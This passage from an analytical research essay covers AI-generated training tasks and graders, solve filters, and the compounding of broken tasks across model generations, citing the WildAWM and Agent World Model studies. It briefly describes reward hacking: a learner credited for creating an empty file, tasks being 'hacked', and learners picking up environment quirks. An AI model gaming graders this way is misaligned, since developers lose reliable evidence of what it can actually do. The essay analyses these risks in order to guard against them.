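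Training each model only on tasks its predecessor solved doesn't by itself cause a stall. If the filter requires only one success in 16 attempts, its difficulty limit is high enough to include every task the successor can use at first. Deleting the discarded tasks also does little harm if the newest model can build similar ones again. The loss lasts when the raw material is scarce, as with real software bugs that people have already fixed. The modeled loss under strict filters is probably too large, because the calculation leaves out hints and the skills that carry over from easier practice.

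False acceptance can accumulate in a different way. A learner rewarded for creating an empty count.txt may come to treat that as finishing the job, and might later write a grader that checks for nothing more. Suppose ordinary mistakes by the builder make 5% of each training set broken, and each percentage point of broken tasks in one set adds *m* points to the next:

next broken share = 5% + *m* × current broken share

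If *m* is 0.5, the broken share settles at 10%. At 0.9 it settles at 50%, and at 1 or more it keeps growing until broken tasks crowd out the rest. If a check catches half of the broken tasks in every generation, the share at an *m* of 0.9 settles at 4.5% instead of 50%, because the check also stops those tasks from damaging the next builder.

The real value of *m* is unknown and could be close to zero. A model that has learned to exploit graders might even be better at spotting their weaknesses. The calculation also assumes that the check stays equally good, but if the damaged builder does its own checking, the check may get worse along with the tasks.

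In this model, progress continues as long as the difficulty limit rises with the learner's ability and checks keep the share of broken tasks low. It stalls if the limit stays fixed, or if damaged builders add broken tasks faster than the checks remove them. A false rejection is also easier to undo than a false acceptance, because the developer only has to reopen a stored file, while undoing a false acceptance may require retraining the model and rechecking every task it has built since. When the evidence about a task is weak, storing it is therefore usually better than deleting it or training on it.

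### Tasks that a stronger model fails

One assumption of the model is that builders can keep supplying tasks hard enough for their successors. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly test this in *Agent World Model in the Wild*. They used only open models to build WildAWM, a set of 341 tasks on simulated personal computers. In one task, a script has to compare a stock list, a parts list and a specification sheet to rank surge protectors. The agent then orders the best one from an online shop, where two candidates match on every listed specification and differ only in their photographs.

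GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks and graders. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 attempted the tasks, and each model could run in any of six agent programs, which makes 18 combinations. Every task got six attempts, three with a hint, and at least one of the six had to succeed. If none did, the builder made the task easier or looked for a fault. If all three attempts without a hint succeeded, the builder made the task harder.

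Hints help more hard tasks pass this filter. On the accepted tasks, the solvers succeeded in 21.3% of attempts without hints and 45.6% with them, a difference of about 1.1 units on the logistic scale. With the same shift, a task that the solvers solve 5% of the time without hints would pass the filter about 45% of the time, compared with 26% if all six attempts were made without hints.

On 33 held-out tasks, GLM-5.2 passed 37.9% of single attempts and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra passed about 60%. Astra failed all eight attempts on 27.3% of the tasks (9 of 33), while the three open models together solved over 95% without hints. The 27.3% and 95% figures probably describe the same 33 tasks, because another percentage in that comparison, 51.5%, matches 17 out of 33 but no whole number out of 341. If so, the open models solved at least eight of the nine tasks that Astra failed.

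This is largely because many solvers were competing with one. Astra's failures were concentrated on particular tasks. If it had a 60% chance of solving every task, eight independent attempts would leave fewer than one task in a thousand unsolved. A different model in a different agent program may try another approach to a task on which Astra keeps making the same mistake.

The task selection also favoured the open models. Each task was included because at least one of their attempts had succeeded, regardless of whether Astra succeeded. The builder had more information than any solver. It could look up the right surge protector in the shop's database, while a solver had to identify it from the instruction and the photographs.

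Some of the nine tasks may be faulty. GLM-5.2 wrote the tasks, judged the attempts and supplied some of the solutions, so a task could seem hard because GLM-5.2 misread the instruction and Astra read it correctly. During synthesis, the grader and two kinds of model judge had to agree on all six attempts, and the finished graders matched the majority of a panel of judges on 95 of 100 sampled attempts. But the builder also learned to make tasks harder by leaving specific names and values out of the instruction, which can make it ambiguous. Wang and colleagues do not describe a human review of the nine tasks. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for Astra's failure rate is roughly 15% to 44%.

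If the nine tasks are sound, they show that rescreening with only the newest model can discard valid tasks. A filter that gave Astra eight attempts would have discarded all nine, although weaker models had solved nearly all of them. Developers should therefore record older models' successes and count them as evidence too.

The experiment doesn't show that a stronger model would learn from these tasks, because both learners were weaker than the builder. They were Qwen models with 35 and 4 billion parameters, and they imitated GLM-5.2's solutions before starting reinforcement learning. Their averages over eight outside benchmarks rose by 10.6 and 8.2 points, respectively, but the larger model had no clear gain on the hardest quarter of the tasks. On the 33 held-out tasks, the larger model improved from 5.7% to 36.0%, slightly below its teacher. Neither learner then built a second set of tasks.

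Wang and colleagues also removed their quality checks one at a time and trained the smaller model on each resulting set. The model's average score covers three outside benchmarks and the 33 held-out tasks.

| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 22.3 |
| All checks | 31.9 |
| Without requiring a successful attempt | 29.3 |
| Without testing whether the judge withstands a false claim about the result | 27.9 |
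| Without removing easy tasks | 26.4 |
| Without requiring the grader to reject the untouched starting state | 24.1 |
| Without requiring the grader and judges to agree | 22.6 |

Dropping the solve requirement did the least damage, and dropping agreement between the grader and the judges removed almost all of the benefit. That fits the view that bad graders matter more than unsolved tasks, but the setup of the comparison favours this result. It used supervised fine-tuning, and the main training recipe keeps only solutions that the grader accepts. If the ablation did the same, unsolved tasks added no training examples, while a loose grader could add wrong ones. Reinforcement learning would also have used compute on the unsolved tasks. WildAWM's version of it gives a task up to three times the usual number of attempts when the first ones all get the same score, so impossible tasks would be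 among those that use the most compute.

### Different builders and different graders

Agent World Model, an earlier pipeline from the same lead author, does not require any successful attempt. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* to generate 1,000 simulated services, such as shops and booking systems, with ten tasks each. The pipeline runs each piece of generated code and returns any error to the builder for correction, up to five times.

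They also compared three builders on 100 environments each. A model judge rated whether the tasks were feasible and looked for bugs.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment code that ran successfully | 86.8% | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Task feasibility, from 1 to 5 | 3.99 | 3.84 | 3.15 |
| Environments with at least one bug | 83% | 89% | 100% |
| Bugs per environment | 2.70 | 2.11 | 3.82 |

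Qwen3.5, an open model, did worst on every measure, so the builder clearly affects how many faults reach the filter. Claude and GPT-5 are harder to rank because Claude's code ran more often, but GPT-5's tasks scored slightly higher for feasibility. The GPT-5 figures match those that Claude gave as judge in another comparison, so Claude probably judged its own environments here as well. Judges can differ considerably. When GPT-5.1 examined GPT-5's environments, it found bugs in fewer of them (74%) than Claude did, but more bugs per environment (4.13).

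Strong models fail many of GPT-5's tasks. On the 17.7% that need at least 11 tool calls, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both failed 69% of the time. The three learners never solved 24 to 28% of their training tasks, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the tasks are hard.

But some of the unsolved tasks must be broken. The two judges estimated that bugs blocked 11.5% and 14% of the tasks in a sample of environments. If that sample is typical and the learners never solved a blocked task, about 41 to 59% of the unsolved tasks are blocked. If the rest are sound, then under the decision rule, keeping the unsolved tasks is worthwhile when the benefit of a sound task is more than 0.7 to 1.4 times the harm of a broken one. This threshold is much lower than the one for pool A, though ambiguous instructions and grading mistakes would raise it.

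The learners improved despite these tasks. The eight-billion-parameter model's score on BFCLv3, a test of tool use, rose from 53.8 to 65.9. The choice of grader seems to have mattered much more than the unsolved tasks. With the same tasks, the four-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.9 to 64.5 when a judge model had access to the changes in the database, but fell to 51.9 when the judge had only the record of the agent's actions.

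Tasks like these are also very cheap to replace, so a developer loses almost nothing by deleting one. Generation cost about $57 per 100 environments, or roughly six cents per task, which is less than Greenblatt's guess for the cost of a single attempt. But generating more tasks does not make up for a filter that removes the hardest kind every time.

### Will self-built tasks suddenly speed up progress?

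Progress might accelerate if better models build better training tasks, which in turn produce better models. In 2025 Greenblatt doubted that this would happen suddenly. He argued that models would help people build mediocre training environments long before they could build good ones alone, so their contribution would grow gradually. Better environments had also contributed to earlier progress, and he expected further improvements to sustain the existing trend rather than exceed it. He accepted that environments built by models could eventually accelerate progress, but saw no reason to expect models to cross a particular threshold within the next year.

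He also guessed that building a good new class of environments takes human engineers a few days, and that models would need about three years to do such work reliably. WildAWM suggests that models can do part of this work sooner, since open models wrote the tasks, the simulated data and the graders. But people still designed the pipeline and its checks, and it produced only 341 tasks, so the paper is weak evidence against a gradual build-up.

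In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt later put the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. His main reason was that models had improved on large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check. He was unsure whether building training environments is such a task, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is reasonable. He also said it was unclear how much harm it does if a fairly large share of environments are badly flawed, which leaves *H* in the decision rule uncertain.

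In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt described tasks that avoid part of the problem. For example, a model might have to train a small network to a given accuracy as quickly as possible on eight processors. The measured time shows progress even when an attempt misses the target, so the model can learn by comparing its failed attempts, and a developer has less reason to require a successful attempt before keeping the task. Greenblatt thinks companies are probably already training on some such tasks. He expects full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and a strong feedback loop after that.

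A more optimistic argument about self-built tasks is that posing a useful puzzle takes less skill than solving it. A student reading a textbook can notice a confusion before they can resolve it. A model could turn such confusions into tasks, train on them, and then understand enough to pose harder ones. This could continue for a long time if checking an answer remains easier than finding it.

Solve filters conflict with this argument because they remove the puzzles that the model can pose but not yet solve. A pipeline that relies on these puzzles needs other evidence that they are valid, such as a planted answer or a rare success found by giving the model enough attempts and hints.

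One objection to the argument itself is that choosing useful puzzles may require understanding the subject, and so may noticing that a learner has picked up a quirk of the environment instead of a real skill. Expertise in one subject may not help much in another. Even if the process works, it could need so many attempts that compute limits its speed. The experiments so far support a narrower version of the argument, in which models can pose puzzles they usually fail but are much less reliable at making sure the instruction is complete and the grader is right. In EvoEnv, for example, GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the environments that had passed every automatic check were faulty.

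This supports people who prioritize sound graders. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." But developers need not discard every task a model fails. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the learner may begin to solve the first group later in training. A reliable grader makes that mixture much safer, because a task the learner cannot yet solve then only wastes compute until the learner finds a correct solution.
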